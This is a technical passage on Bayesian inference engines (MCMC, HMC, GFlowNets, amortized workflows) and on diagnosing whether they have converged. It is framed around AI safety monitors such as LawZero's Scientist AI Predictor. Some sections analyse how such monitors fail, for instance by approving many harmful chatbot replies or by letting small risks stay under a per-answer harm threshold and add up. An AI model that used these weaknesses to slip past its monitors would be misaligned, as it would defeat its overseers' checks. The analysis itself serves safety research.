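Most MCMC methods build on the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which walks from state to state. A state gives a value to every unknown. Let π(s) be the joint probability of state s and the evidence, and let q(s′ | s) be the probability of proposing a move to s′ when the walk is at s. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a proposal s′ at random from q.
2. Compute the acceptance probability, a = min(1, [π(s′) · q(s | s′)] / [π(s) · q(s′ | s)]).
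3. Move to s′ with probability a. Otherwise stay at s and count it again.

The engine's estimate of the probability of y is the share of steps at which y was true.

The lawn with wet grass has four states: rain only (0.162), sprinkler only (0.072), both (0.018) and neither (0.0072). If each proposal flips either rain or the sprinkler with equal probability, a move and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, so q cancels. From "rain only", the engine accepts a move to "both" with probability 0.018 / 0.162 = 0.11 and a move to "neither" with probability 0.0072 / 0.162 = 0.04. It always accepts the reverse moves, because they lead to a more probable state.

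The rule works because it balances the moves between every pair of states. In the posterior, "rain only" has probability 0.625 and "both" has 0.069. A walk that visits them in those proportions goes from the first to the second on 0.625 × 0.5 × 0.111 = 3.5% of steps, and back on 0.069 × 0.5 × 1 = 3.5%. The same is true of every other pair, so once the walk reaches the right proportions, it keeps them.

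The engine never needs the total of 0.2592 because only ratios matter. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes this kind of total as usually the only part of a posterior that is hard to compute. Skipping it saves no work in the lawn example, but in a model with 10³⁰ combinations, each step still compares only two of them.

### Hamiltonian and sequential Monte Carlo

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) replaces small random steps with long directed ones when the unknowns are continuous. It treats the current state as a ball on a landscape whose height is the negative logarithm of π, so probable states lie in valleys. Each iteration gives the ball a random push, simulates its path in many small steps, and proposes the state where the path ends. Each small step uses the slope, or gradient, of the landscape. An exact simulation would keep the ball's energy constant, and the engine would accept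 every proposal. Because the steps have a finite size, the energy changes slightly, and the engine accepts with probability min(1, e⁻ᵈ), where d is the increase in energy. A widely used version, the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), chooses the length of the path automatically. HMC can't update a yes-or-no variable such as rain, because the landscape has no slope along it, so an engine must sum over such variables exactly or use another method for them.

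*Sequential Monte Carlo* updates a population of candidates in stages as it processes the data. For the coin with unknown bias, it might start with 1,000 biases drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If the first flip is heads, the engine weights each candidate by its bias and draws a new population in proportion to the weights, so high biases become more common. It repeats this for each later flip, usually with a few MCMC steps in between so that copies of the same candidate spread out. Multiplying the average weights from the stages gives an estimate of the marginal likelihood, which is why Karwowski and colleagues could use the method to score programs. The estimates approach the exact values as the population grows. With a limited population, an early data point can eliminate every candidate in a region that later data would have favoured.

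### Right in the limit, but not in every run

If a Metropolis-Hastings walk can get from any state to any other, the share of time it spends in each state approaches that state's posterior probability, wherever it started. Continuous models need further technical conditions, but the result covers a wide range of world models. It doesn't give the number of steps needed for a good approximation.

A small change to the lawn example can make that number very large. Suppose the sprinkler has a rain sensor, so it runs on 10% of dry mornings but only one rainy morning in a million, and dew is also a one-in-a-million event. Wet grass now has two realistic explanations, rain only (0.18) and sprinkler only (0.072), so P(rain | wet) = 0.18 / 0.252 = 0.714. A walk that flips one variable at a time can get from one explanation to the other only through "both" or "neither", which are extremely improbable.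 Crossing takes about 800,000 steps on average. A walk of 2,000 steps that starts in "rain only" has a 99.75% chance of never reaching the other explanation, in which case its estimate of P(rain | wet) is 1.

The guarantee still holds for this walk, and a proof that the code implements the walk correctly would hold too. The problem is the choice of proposals. If the engine sometimes flipped both variables together, it would accept a move from "rain only" to "sprinkler only" with probability 0.072 / 0.18 = 0.4, and a few dozen steps would be enough to visit both. A designer can see this in an example with two causes, but in a model with thousands of variables, it's much harder to know in advance which states form separate regions or which moves connect them.

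### What one query can cost

Suppose an engine runs HMC with 4 chains, or separate walks, of 2,000 iterations each, and every iteration takes 100 gradient steps. That makes 4 × 2,000 × 100 = 800,000 model evaluations. If each takes 0.05 seconds, the query takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. Running each chain on its own machine reduces the wait to under three hours, but the total computation stays the same.

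The answer is less precise than one would expect from the number of iterations. Engines often discard the first half of each chain, which leaves 4,000 draws here. Successive draws also resemble each other. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) reports that NUTS draws on neural networks are typically worth about a tenth as many independent ones. At that rate, the 11 hours produce the equivalent of 400 independent draws. An answer near 0.69 would have a standard error of about 0.023, and halving that error would take four times as many draws. An event with a probability of one in 1,000 would probably not appear at all.

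The engine can reuse the samples for any query with the same evidence, so a doctor who asks a hundred questions about one patient needs only one run. A safety monitor that judges a new action in a new situation every few seconds would need a new run each time.

The most extreme historical case treated all the weights of a neural network as unknowns. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran full HMC on 512 of Google's TPUv3 AI chips. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, this took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the training data, while ordinary training takes a few hundred. Averaging over the sampled networks gave significantly better predictions than ordinary training, but there were signs that the chains had not mixed completely. An online comment, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior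 of NN training*, argues that the sampler didn't cover the posterior properly. Nobody can settle the disagreement by comparing the samples with the exact posterior, because the exact posterior is unknown.

Samplers now need much less computation than they did then. Sommer and colleagues start each chain from a network trained in the ordinary way, so the chain doesn't have to find a good region first. It then takes 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, with two gradient evaluations per step. At 0.05 seconds per evaluation, that would be an hour and 40 minutes per chain. The method was up to ten times faster than earlier ones based on NUTS, and its predictions were at least as good. Its running time is also easier to predict, because the number of steps NUTS takes can vary widely between problems.

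Part of this speed comes from skipping the Metropolis-Hastings correction. With the correction, the sampler must take smaller steps as a model gains parameters, or too many of its proposals are rejected. Without it, the sampler converges to a distribution close to the posterior but not equal to it. Sommer and colleagues choose a step size that should make this error smaller than the errors from a poor starting point and a limited number of draws. The trade-off is sensible for prediction, but an auditor should record it, because running the sampler longer won't lead to the exact posterior unless the steps also shrink.

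These samplers still have trouble with large data sets. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) points out that this method, like most MCMC, uses the full data set to compute every gradient. The paper studies whether random subsets could replace it, as in ordinary deep learning, despite the noise they add to each step.

### Training a network to do the inference

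Bengio and colleagues chose a trained network over MCMC in their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI. They wrote that MCMC can be very slow and inaccurate, particularly because its walks have trouble moving between separated regions.

One of the training methods they favour is the generative flow network, or *GFlowNet*, which builds an explanation piece by piece. The aim is for the network to produce each complete explanation s with a probability proportional to π(s). In the simplest case, where only one sequence of choices leads to each explanation, training pushes the network towards

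Z · P(s) = π(s) for every s,

where P(s) is the product of the probabilities of the network's choices and Z is a single learned number. If the equation holds for every explanation, the training loss is zero, P is exactly the posterior, and Z is the total probability of the evidence. For the lawn with the rain sensor, Z would be 0.252, and the network would produce "rain only" with probability 0.714 and "sprinkler only" with probability 0.286.

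Training can check this equation only on proposed explanations. Suppose the network almost always produces "rain only" and has learned Z = 0.18. Then Z · P(s) = 0.18 × 1 = 0.18, which is correct for that explanation. The loss is zero on nearly everything the network produces, yet the network puts P(rain | wet) at 1, the same wrong answer as the short MCMC walk.

Bengio and colleagues accept that training can miss regions in this way. They compare the problem to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. As a partial remedy, they propose giving the system every existing scientific theory as a candidate, so that it at least doesn't overlook explanations people have already found. A network can also use patterns in the regions it knows to guess where others might be. This gives it an advantage over a walk that starts from nothing on every query, but its answer then depends on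 how good the guess was.

As of the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, researchers had tried these methods only on specialised theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model. In practice, the proposed system's inference network would also estimate how probable the data are under each theory. When that probability is hard to calculate, the network would tend to underestimate it, and the theory would lose weight. Bengio and colleagues see this as a benefit because it would lead the system to use chemistry for large molecules instead of quantum equations it can't solve. But an auditor couldn't easily tell whether a theory had a low weight because the data count against it or because the calculation was too hard.

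### The safety argument for Scientist AI

LawZero, the nonprofit that develops Scientist AI, presented a formal safety argument for this design in a July 2026 paper. In it, Bengio and colleagues argue separately for the accuracy and the safety of the trained network, which they call the Predictor.

The case for the Predictor's accuracy is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as data and computation grow without limit. Its main premise is that the Predictor's answers converge to the Bayesian posterior on the queries it will face. This premise implies that unjustified confidence becomes rare. For example, the share of queries on which the Predictor gives a probability above 0.99 while the posterior gives less than 0.98 shrinks towards zero as training continues. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the premise, which is an assumption. After any finite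 amount of training, the Predictor may remain overconfident on some rare queries. Measuring how far a given Predictor is from the posterior is left to future work.

The safety case concerns a worse possibility, that training produces a network whose errors fit together to cause some specified harm. It gives the bound

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound on the fraction after training would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers. Neither number can be computed in practice.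 Tests could show that R is too large but couldn't establish that it is small.

One of their illustrations is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to harm 100 users over 100 important turns each, the Predictor would have to approve 10,000 bad replies. If 1% of networks made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure shouldn't reassure anyone much, because errors in a single network are rarely independent. If one misconception about vulnerable users caused all 10,000 approvals, the fraction of networks making all of them could be close to 1%. The argument is more convincing for harms that require many unrelated mistakes.

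"Dangerous" also has a restricted meaning here, describing a Predictor that raises the probability of harm too much according to the posterior, not according to the truth. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is toxic, the posterior will give it a low probability of harm, so a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly and approves the chemical counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues state this limit and exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

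Ordinary, auditable code surrounds the Predictor. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the chance at 55%. Before releasing that number, the code has the Predictor estimate the probability of harm if the user sees it and if the user does not. If the first estimate is, say, 30% and exceeds the second by more than a set threshold, the code withholds the answer.

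An auditor can read this rule and confirm that it runs on every query, but both numbers it compares come from the trained network. If the network put the chance of harm at 1% in both cases, the same audited code would release the answer. The rule also checks each answer separately, so small increases in risk can accumulate. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds of some harm by 0.1, just under the threshold, and their effects added up, the odds would rise by a factor of about 148. A one-in-10,000 risk would become about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers have to check or assume that such accumulation stays within bounds.

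The arguments for a trained Predictor are mostly practical. It can answer fast enough to check an AI agent's actions as they happen, which a sampler that takes 11 hours can't do. Developers can also keep improving it with simulated examples after the real data run out. Its accuracy holds only in the limit, but the same is true of MCMC, so this isn't a reason to prefer MCMC.

But the limit is better supported for MCMC. A long enough run on a suitable model provably reaches the posterior, while no comparable theorem shows that training a large network reaches zero loss. If a sampler's answer is doubtful, a user can also run that query for longer, start it somewhere else or try different proposals. Scientist AI can use more time on a query too, by averaging over more explanations from a second network, the Explainer. But the Predictor still evaluates each explanation, so the extra time reduces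 random variation without correcting the Predictor's errors. For a few important questions that can wait a day, the sampler is the better choice if its model is small enough.

### Letting a network propose and a rule correct

The q in the Metropolis-Hastings formula can be a trained network. For the lawn with the rain sensor, suppose a network proposes "rain only" 90% of the time and "sprinkler only" 10% of the time, regardless of the current state. The correct proportions are 71.4% and 28.6%. For a move from "rain only" to "sprinkler only", the acceptance ratio is (0.072 × 0.9) / (0.18 × 0.1) = 3.6, which the formula caps at a probability of 1. For the reverse move, it is (0.18 × 0.1) / (0.072 × 0.9) = 0.28. The walk therefore accepts every proposed move to "sprinkler only", which the network proposes too rarely, and rejects most proposed moves from there back to "rain only", which it proposes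 too often. In the long run, the walk spends the correct 71.4% of its time in "rain only".

With a learned proposal, the walk keeps the full convergence guarantee of Metropolis-Hastings, provided that the network doesn't change during the run and gives every possible state some chance of being proposed. A bad network slows the walk but doesn't change the distribution it converges to. The slowdown can still make the walk impractical. If the network proposes "sprinkler only" once in a million steps, the walk is about as stuck as it was without a network.

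In *importance weighting*, the engine keeps every draw s from the network and corrects it with the weight π(s) / q(s). With the same network, 1,000 draws would contain about 900 of "rain only", each with weight 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2, and 100 of "sprinkler only", each weighted 0.072 / 0.1 = 0.72. The total weights are 180 and 72, so P(rain | wet) = 180 / 252 = 0.714. This answer also becomes exact as the number of draws grows, again only if the network can produce every possible state.

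The method fails badly when the network almost never samples a region. Suppose it produces "sprinkler only" once in 10,000 draws. About nine in ten sets of 1,000 draws will contain no such case, and the answer will be 1. If one does appear, its weight is 720, against a total of about 180 for all the other draws, and the answer drops to 0.2. Very uneven weights are a useful warning sign, but they are absent in the more common case, where all the weights are equal.

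### The Amortized Bayesian Workflow

A system can use the network's answer when it looks good enough and spend more computation only when it doesn't. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, built such a system for people who need to fit one model to thousands of data sets. They first train a network on simulated data and check its answers on further simulations, where the true values are known. Each real data set then goes through up to three steps:

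1. The network produces 2,000 draws. The system accepts them if a summary of the data is similar enough to the training data. The cut-off is strict enough to reject about 5% of data sets even when nothing is wrong.
2. For rejected data sets, the system applies importance weights to the same draws, after smoothing the largest weights. It accepts the result if the weights are not too uneven.
3. For the rest, it runs 2,048 short HMC chains that start from the network's draws, and accepts the result if the chains agree.

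They tested the workflow on four problems:

| Problem | Data sets | Accepted from network | Accepted after weighting | Accepted after MCMC | Unresolved | Workflow time | MCMC for all (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 min | 85 min |
| Regression with yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 min | 688 min |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 min | 2,217 min |
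| Human decision times | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 min | 11,594 min |

The whole workflow took about half a day, including training, compared with an estimated ten days for MCMC alone. Only 3% of the data sets reached the third step, but they took almost 80% of the time. For the extreme-value problem, the researchers deliberately used test data from a wider range than the training data, and the network's acceptance rate fell to about half.

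The workflow's guarantees depend on which step produced the answer. Answers from the second and third steps become exact with enough draws or long enough chains, as long as the network or the walk can reach every region. Answers from the first step, which made up 89% of the total, have no such guarantee. The test at that step only checks for unfamiliar data, and Li and colleagues warn that an answer can be poor even when the data are familiar. When they compared samples of the results with long NUTS runs, the draws accepted at the first step were less accurate than those from the later steps, though still good for most data sets.

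They recommend that people with high-stakes applications send every data set through the second step, and through MCMC where necessary. This would often be practical. On the decision-time problem, weighting took about 1.9 seconds per data set, so weighting all 15,000 would take around eight hours, while running MCMC on all of them would take eight days. A builder has good reason to run the extra step on questions whose answers nobody can check, because no later feedback will reveal which of the network's answers were poor.

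On the extreme-value and decision-time problems, chains that started from the network's rejected draws needed less warm-up than chains that started from random points. On the other two problems, starting from rejected draws had little or no benefit.

The savings depend on using one model many times. A system that writes a new program for each question would have to train a new network each time, or use one that can handle programs it wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues also expect more difficulty when a model has more than about ten unknowns, and a realistic world model would have far more than ten.

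Both kinds of correction also require the engine to compute π(s) for any state. An explicit world model makes this possible because it is a joint distribution written as tables or code. Scientist AI divides the work similarly, with an Explainer that proposes explanations and a Predictor that evaluates them. But the Predictor is also a trained network, so its evaluations can contain the same kind of error that a fixed rule would correct.

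## Checking whether an answer has converged

Even with a perfect world model and bug-free code, a sampler's error on a query depends on how rare the queried event is and on whether the chains have reached every region of the posterior. More draws reduce the error for rare events, and you can calculate how many are needed. Missed regions are harder to deal with because a run can miss one and still pass all the usual checks.

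### Rare events

Suppose an engine can make independent draws from the exact posterior, which is better than an MCMC walk normally manages. It estimates the probability p of an event as the share of its n draws that contain the event. The typical error, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p) / (n · p)).

With 10,000 draws, this gives:

| True probability | Typical relative error | Chance that no draw contains the event | Draws needed for a 10% error |
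|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | Practically zero | 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32% | 0.005% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 37% | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 1,000% | 99% | 100 million |

In the last row, 99% of runs return zero. A run that includes the event once returns 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high.

If an event doesn't occur in n independent draws, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so after 10,000 draws the engine should report "below 0.0003" instead of zero. Showing that a risk is below one in a million would take about 3 million draws. If the model is small enough, an exact engine can answer questions about rare harms without sampling.

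### Two separated regions

Suppose the posterior has two separate regions, holding 70% and 30% of the probability, and no chain crosses between them during a run. A random starting point leads to the larger region with probability 0.9. All four chains therefore miss the smaller region with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, and when they do, they agree. If a drug is harmful only in the smaller region, the engine then puts the probability of harm at 0, although the correct probability under the model is 0.3. The same draws still give the right answer to any query whose answer is the same in both regions.

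Adding chains helps slowly, since it takes 29 of them for a 95% chance that at least one finds the smaller region. Even then, about 10% of the pooled draws fall there instead of the correct 30%, because the number of chains in each region depends on where they started.

### Comparing chains with R-hat

The usual first check is to run at least four chains from widely scattered starting points and compare them. *R-hat* measures how much they disagree. If N is the number of draws per chain, W is the average variance within the chains and V is the variance of the chains' means, then

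R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + V/W).

When the chains cover the same distribution, V is tiny and R-hat is close to 1. Software usually cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so a chain that drifts also raises R-hat. Suppose the larger region is centred on 0 and the smaller on 10, each with a variance of 1, and one of four 1,000-draw chains is in the smaller region. Six of the eight half-chains have means near 0 and two near 10, so V is about 21.4 and R-hat is about 4.7. If all four chains are in the larger region, R-hat is about 1.00.

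The traditional pass mark was 1.1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, showed that this version of R-hat can pass chains that clearly disagree. They simulated sets of four chains 1,000 times and gave one chain in each set only a third of the variance of the others. R-hat stayed well below 1.1 every time, because the means still agreed. It also stayed low when they shifted one chain of a distribution with infinite variance. Their revised R-hat, now standard, works like this:

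1. Rank all S draws from all the chains together, and replace the draw with rank r by Φ⁻¹((r − 3/8) / (S − 1/4)). The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so extreme values lose their influence.
2. Compute R-hat from the new values.
3. Do the same for each draw's distance from the median, which reveals chains with different spreads.
4. Take the larger of the two results, and accept the draws only if it is below 1.01.

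For a query about an event, the engine can compute R-hat on a variable that is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. If the event never occurs in any chain, the within-chain variance W is zero and R-hat is undefined. The software should count that as a failed check, because the chains contain no information about how well they explored the event.

Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, compute R-hat separately at different quantiles to detect disagreement between chains in more parts of the distribution. They still call diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem". Most diagnostics examine one variable at a time, so they can miss differences in how variables relate to each other. If x equals y in one chain and −y in another, each variable can have the same distribution in both chains even though the joint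 distributions differ. To detect such differences, *NFDiag* (2026) fits a normalizing flow, a neural network that represents a joint distribution, to the draws. Its tests go up to 125 dimensions.

### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size*, or ESS, is the number of independent draws that a run's correlated draws are worth. For S draws in total,

ESS = S / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)),

where ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further step, the sum is 9 and 8,000 draws are worth about 420. The standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/ESS).

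Each query has its own effective sample size (ESS), because some quantities change quickly along a chain and others slowly. Vehtari and colleagues recommend an ESS above 400, partly because R-hat is unreliable with fewer than about 50 effective draws per half-chain. They also compute a "tail" ESS, the lower of the ESS values for the 5% and 95% quantiles. Tail ESS is useful for reporting intervals, but a one-in-a-million event lies far beyond either quantile, and estimating its probability to within 10% would take an ESS of 100 million.

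Like R-hat, ESS can fail to detect that the chains have missed a separated region. Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, ran four chains on a distribution with two equally probable regions, all starting in the same one. After 20,000 steps each, every chain had missed half the distribution. Over 30 repetitions, the highest R-hat was 1.0023 and the lowest ESS was 4,858, so every run passed both checks easily.

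### Divergences

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has an extra check because it simulates the path of a ball whose energy should stay constant. The software records a *divergence* if the energy error exceeds a limit, which is 1,000 by default in Stan. At that error, the chance of accepting the state would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A divergence usually means that the steps are too large for some narrow part of the posterior, which the chain may be unable to explore.

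*Posterior SBC* uses a model of 50 groups with five observations each, where an unknown τ controls how much the groups' averages differ. When τ is 1, the averages spread over a range of about 1, and a sampler step of 0.1 works well. When τ is 0.01, the averages lie within about 0.01 of each other, and the same step is ten times too long. The posterior is shaped like a funnel, and chains have trouble entering its neck. Writing each average as μ₀ + τ · z, where μ₀ is the overall average and z follows a standard normal distribution, defines the same model but often removes the funnel. Which version works better depends on the data, so a language model that writes the program before seeing the data can easily choose the wrong one.

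In one funnel-shaped example, divergences revealed the bias that R-hat missed even with very long chains. In other cases, divergences have missed problems or given false alarms. They also don't show the size or direction of the bias, and many other MCMC methods have no equivalent.

### Importance weights and Pareto k-hat

An engine that corrects a network's draws with importance weights has no chains to compare. Its main risk is that a few huge weights dominate the answer. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a standard curve for extreme values to the largest weights. From S draws, they use the largest S/5 or 3√S weights, whichever is fewer, so 134 out of 2,000. Above a cut-off u, the curve gives a weight w a density proportional to

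(1 + k(w − u)/σ)^(−1/k − 1),

where σ sets the scale and a larger k means that very large weights are more common. The estimate of k is called *Pareto k-hat*.

| k-hat | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The weights have finite variance, and the error shrinks at the usual rate |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but estimates are usable after smoothing the largest weights |
| 0.7 to 1 | More draws help too slowly to be practical |
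| 1 or more | The weights have no finite mean, and the bias can be large |

If the posterior for some delay is exponential with a mean of one day, and the network draws from an exponential with a shorter mean of m days, then k = 1 − m. A mean of a third of a day gives k = 0.67, which just passes, while a mean of a fifth of a day gives k = 0.8, which fails. With fewer than 2,000 draws, Li and colleagues use a stricter limit of 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), which is 0.5 for 100 draws.

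Weights can also make the probability of a rare event easier to estimate. If a designer finds a distribution in which a one-in-a-million event occurs in half the draws, 10,000 weighted draws could estimate its probability to within about 1%. But the designer has to know how the event could come about, and k-hat can't reveal a cause that never appears in the draws.

### Limits on any convergence test

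The checks so far all depend on draws the engine has already made, so they can miss a region the chains never reached. Suppose Metropolis-Hastings takes its proposals from a fixed distribution, such as a trained network, that proposes a state in some important region once in a million draws. If four chains make 10,000 proposals in total, there is a 99% chance that none of them reaches the region. The chains then take the same steps as they would if the region had zero probability, so any diagnostic computed from them that would pass in that case also passes here, even though the answer is wrong. Brown (2026), in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, proved that as the chance of reaching the region shrinks towards zero, the probability that R-hat passes while every chain is wrong approaches 1.

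Adding more diagnostics doesn't solve this, because most of them compare averages, and different distributions can have the same averages. For example, a sampler for a fair die can have the correct mean and variance but never land on 2 or 5, if it lands on 3 and 4 with probability 5/18 each and on 1 and 6 with probability 4/18 each. Five well-chosen averages would expose any error for a die, which has only six outcomes, but a continuous variable has infinitely many possible values. Matsui Smola proved that, for any finite list of averages on a continuous distribution, some chain matches them all at every step and converges in the long run, yet is wrong at every step.

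Monitoring more quantities reduces the largest error that can go undetected. Late in a run, the best quantities to monitor are close to the ones that change most slowly. But an engineer has to estimate those quantities from trial runs, which won't reveal a region that they all miss.

A test could instead analyse the sampler's code. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, proved that this is hard too. They measure error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A test receives the chain's rule, a number of steps t, and a guarantee that the chain gets reasonably close to its target from any start within t_max steps. It only has to distinguish a chain that is within 1/4 − δ of its target by step t from one that is still more than 1/4 + δ away at step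 c·t. Chains in between don't matter. The results are:

- For one given starting state, the problem is SZK-hard. SZK is a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient general solution. This holds for any c from 1 up to (t_max/4t) · ln(2/(1 + 4δ)).
- For the worst starting state, it is coNP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as proving that a set of logical rules has no solution. The permitted range of c is different.
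- With no guarantee about t_max, it is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder still.

The gap can be wide. With t = 1,000, t_max = 1 million and δ = 1/8, the first result covers tests that only have to distinguish a chain within 1/8 of its target after 1,000 steps from one still 3/8 away after 71,000 steps.

Like the hardness results for exact inference, these results concern worst cases. They show that it can be hard to determine whether stopping before 5 · t_max steps is safe. A builder who can prove a value for t_max doesn't need a test, because running the chain for that many steps brings it within 0.001 of its target from any start. For most realistic models, nobody has a useful value for t_max.

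### Testing the engine on simulated data

*Simulation-based calibration* (SBC) gets around the lack of known answers by making up problems that have them. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw true values for the unknowns from the model's starting distribution, the prior.
2. Simulate data from those values.
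3. Run the engine on the data and keep M roughly independent draws.
4. Choose a test quantity and count how many draws give it a lower value than the true values do. This count is the rank. Break ties at random.
5. Repeat many times, and check that every rank from 0 to M is equally common.

This works because, given the data, the true values are a random draw from the posterior. A correct engine's draws come from the same distribution, so each true value is equally likely to have any rank among them.

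SBC can detect regions that the chains missed even when R-hat doesn't. Suppose every simulated data set produces a posterior like the two-region example, with the smaller region at higher values. The true value lies in the smaller region 30% of the time, and all four chains miss that region 66% of the time. With 99 draws, the true value would therefore rank above all of them in about 20% of simulations instead of the expected 1%, a difference large enough to notice with fifty simulations.

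Whether the check catches a faulty engine depends on the test quantity. For the coin with unknown bias, an engine that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior will pass if the test quantity is the bias itself, because the true bias also came from the prior and its rank is therefore uniform. Modrák and colleagues recommend adding a test quantity that depends on the data, such as the probability of the observed data given the unknowns. The engine then fails, because after one flip the true bias gives the observed result a higher probability than a random draw from the prior does two-thirds of the time, instead of half the time.

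Passing SBC shows only that the engine is calibrated on average over data sets that the model itself generates. If the engine overestimates on some data sets and underestimates on others, the errors can cancel. If it fails on one data set in 1,000, then 1,000 simulations will contain about one bad rank, which no uniformity test can detect. The user's data set could be of the kind that fails. SBC also can't detect that a model is wrong about the world, because the same model produces the test data. It is also slow. If a query takes 11 hours, 100 simulations would take 46 days on one machine.

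*Posterior SBC* focuses the test on the data at hand. It draws "true" values from the engine's posterior for the real data, simulates new data from them, and runs the engine again on the real and new data together. In the example with 50 groups, ordinary SBC missed the problem even after many simulations, but posterior SBC detected it. A biased engine could still remain consistent as data are added, though the paper describes this as very unlikely. An engine that always stays in the larger of two regions would do so, because it behaves like a correct engine for a model without the smaller region.

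*Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) goes a step further and uses simulations to adjust an engine's intervals so that they are roughly calibrated.

### Coupled chains, perfect sampling and bidirectional Monte Carlo

*Coupled chains* can remove the bias that comes from stopping early. The engine runs two chains, X and Y, with Y one step behind, and uses related random numbers so that they can meet and then move together. If they meet at step τ, then for any quantity h and any chosen step k, it computes

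H = h(Xₖ) + the sum of h(Xₜ) − h(Yₜ₋₁) over every step t from k + 1 to τ − 1.

Under fairly mild conditions, the average of H over many pairs approaches the exact posterior mean, even for a small k. In the two-region example, however, 82% of pairs start with both chains in the same region and can meet quickly. The other pairs can't meet until one chain crosses, and the correction for the missing region comes entirely from those few very long runs. With ten pairs, there is a 14% chance that every pair starts with both chains in the same region and there is no warning. This is about the same as the 12% chance that 20 separate chains all miss the smaller region.

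*Perfect sampling* produces draws from the exact posterior. It follows chains from every possible state, starting at some point in the past and using the same random numbers for all of them. If they have all merged by the present, the starting state no longer matters and the current state is an exact draw. If not, the engine starts further back and reuses the old random numbers for the later steps. The lawn has only four states once the grass is wet. With the rain sensor, the chains would typically take hundreds of thousands of steps to merge, but the engine wouldn't stop early with a wrong answer. Most large models have too many states to follow, unless their structure guarantees that a few extreme chains enclose all the others. The draws are still random, so 10,000 of them would probably miss a one-in-a-million event.

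*Bidirectional Monte Carlo* works on simulated data, where the values that generated the data are an exact draw from the posterior. The engine moves from the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions, which gives an estimate of the log marginal likelihood that is too low on average. Running the same series backwards from the exact draw gives an estimate that is too high on average. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) proved in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* that the average gap between the two estimates is at least the Jeffreys divergence (the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions) between the distribution of the engine's draws and the true posterior.

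The threshold for convergence should depend on how the answer will be used. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) describes agreement to within about 1 unit of log probability as good enough for estimating marginal likelihoods. Suppose an engine puts 90% and 10% of its draws in two regions that should have 70% and 30%, but is otherwise perfect. The Jeffreys divergence is only 0.27, so the engine could pass while reporting a 0.3 probability of harm as 0.1.

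The proof applies only to simulated data and to samplers that work through intermediate distributions, such as sequential Monte Carlo. For real data, Grosse and colleagues first fit the model's general settings to the data, then use those settings to simulate similar data, and check that the sampler behaves the same way on the real and simulated data.

### Abstaining when a check fails

An engine can withhold its answer when a check fails. In the workflow that Li and colleagues tested, 183 of 34,526 data sets, or about 0.5%, ended without an accepted answer. They recommend following these up with a longer warm-up, a different sampler or a revised model. If the engine is a safety monitor, the natural default is to block the action until someone has followed up.

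Automatic retries can turn a justified warning into a wrong answer. In the two-region example, the four chains disagree in 34% of runs, and R-hat correctly flags those runs. If the engine keeps choosing new starting points until R-hat passes, it will almost always finish with all four chains in the larger region. Deleting the one chain that disagrees has the same effect. The engine should keep the draws from every attempt and abstain until the disagreement is explained.

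Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, look for the explanation by computing R-hat for every pair of chains and linking the pairs that agree. Two or more linked groups suggest separate regions, while a chain with no links may be the only one in its region or may be mixing badly. At least two chains must reach a region to confirm it, and in the two-region example only 19% of sets of eight chains would put two or more in the smaller region. The graph also doesn't show how much probability each region holds, so the engine would still need a sampler that can move between regions before it could answer.

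### Running the checks on millions of queries

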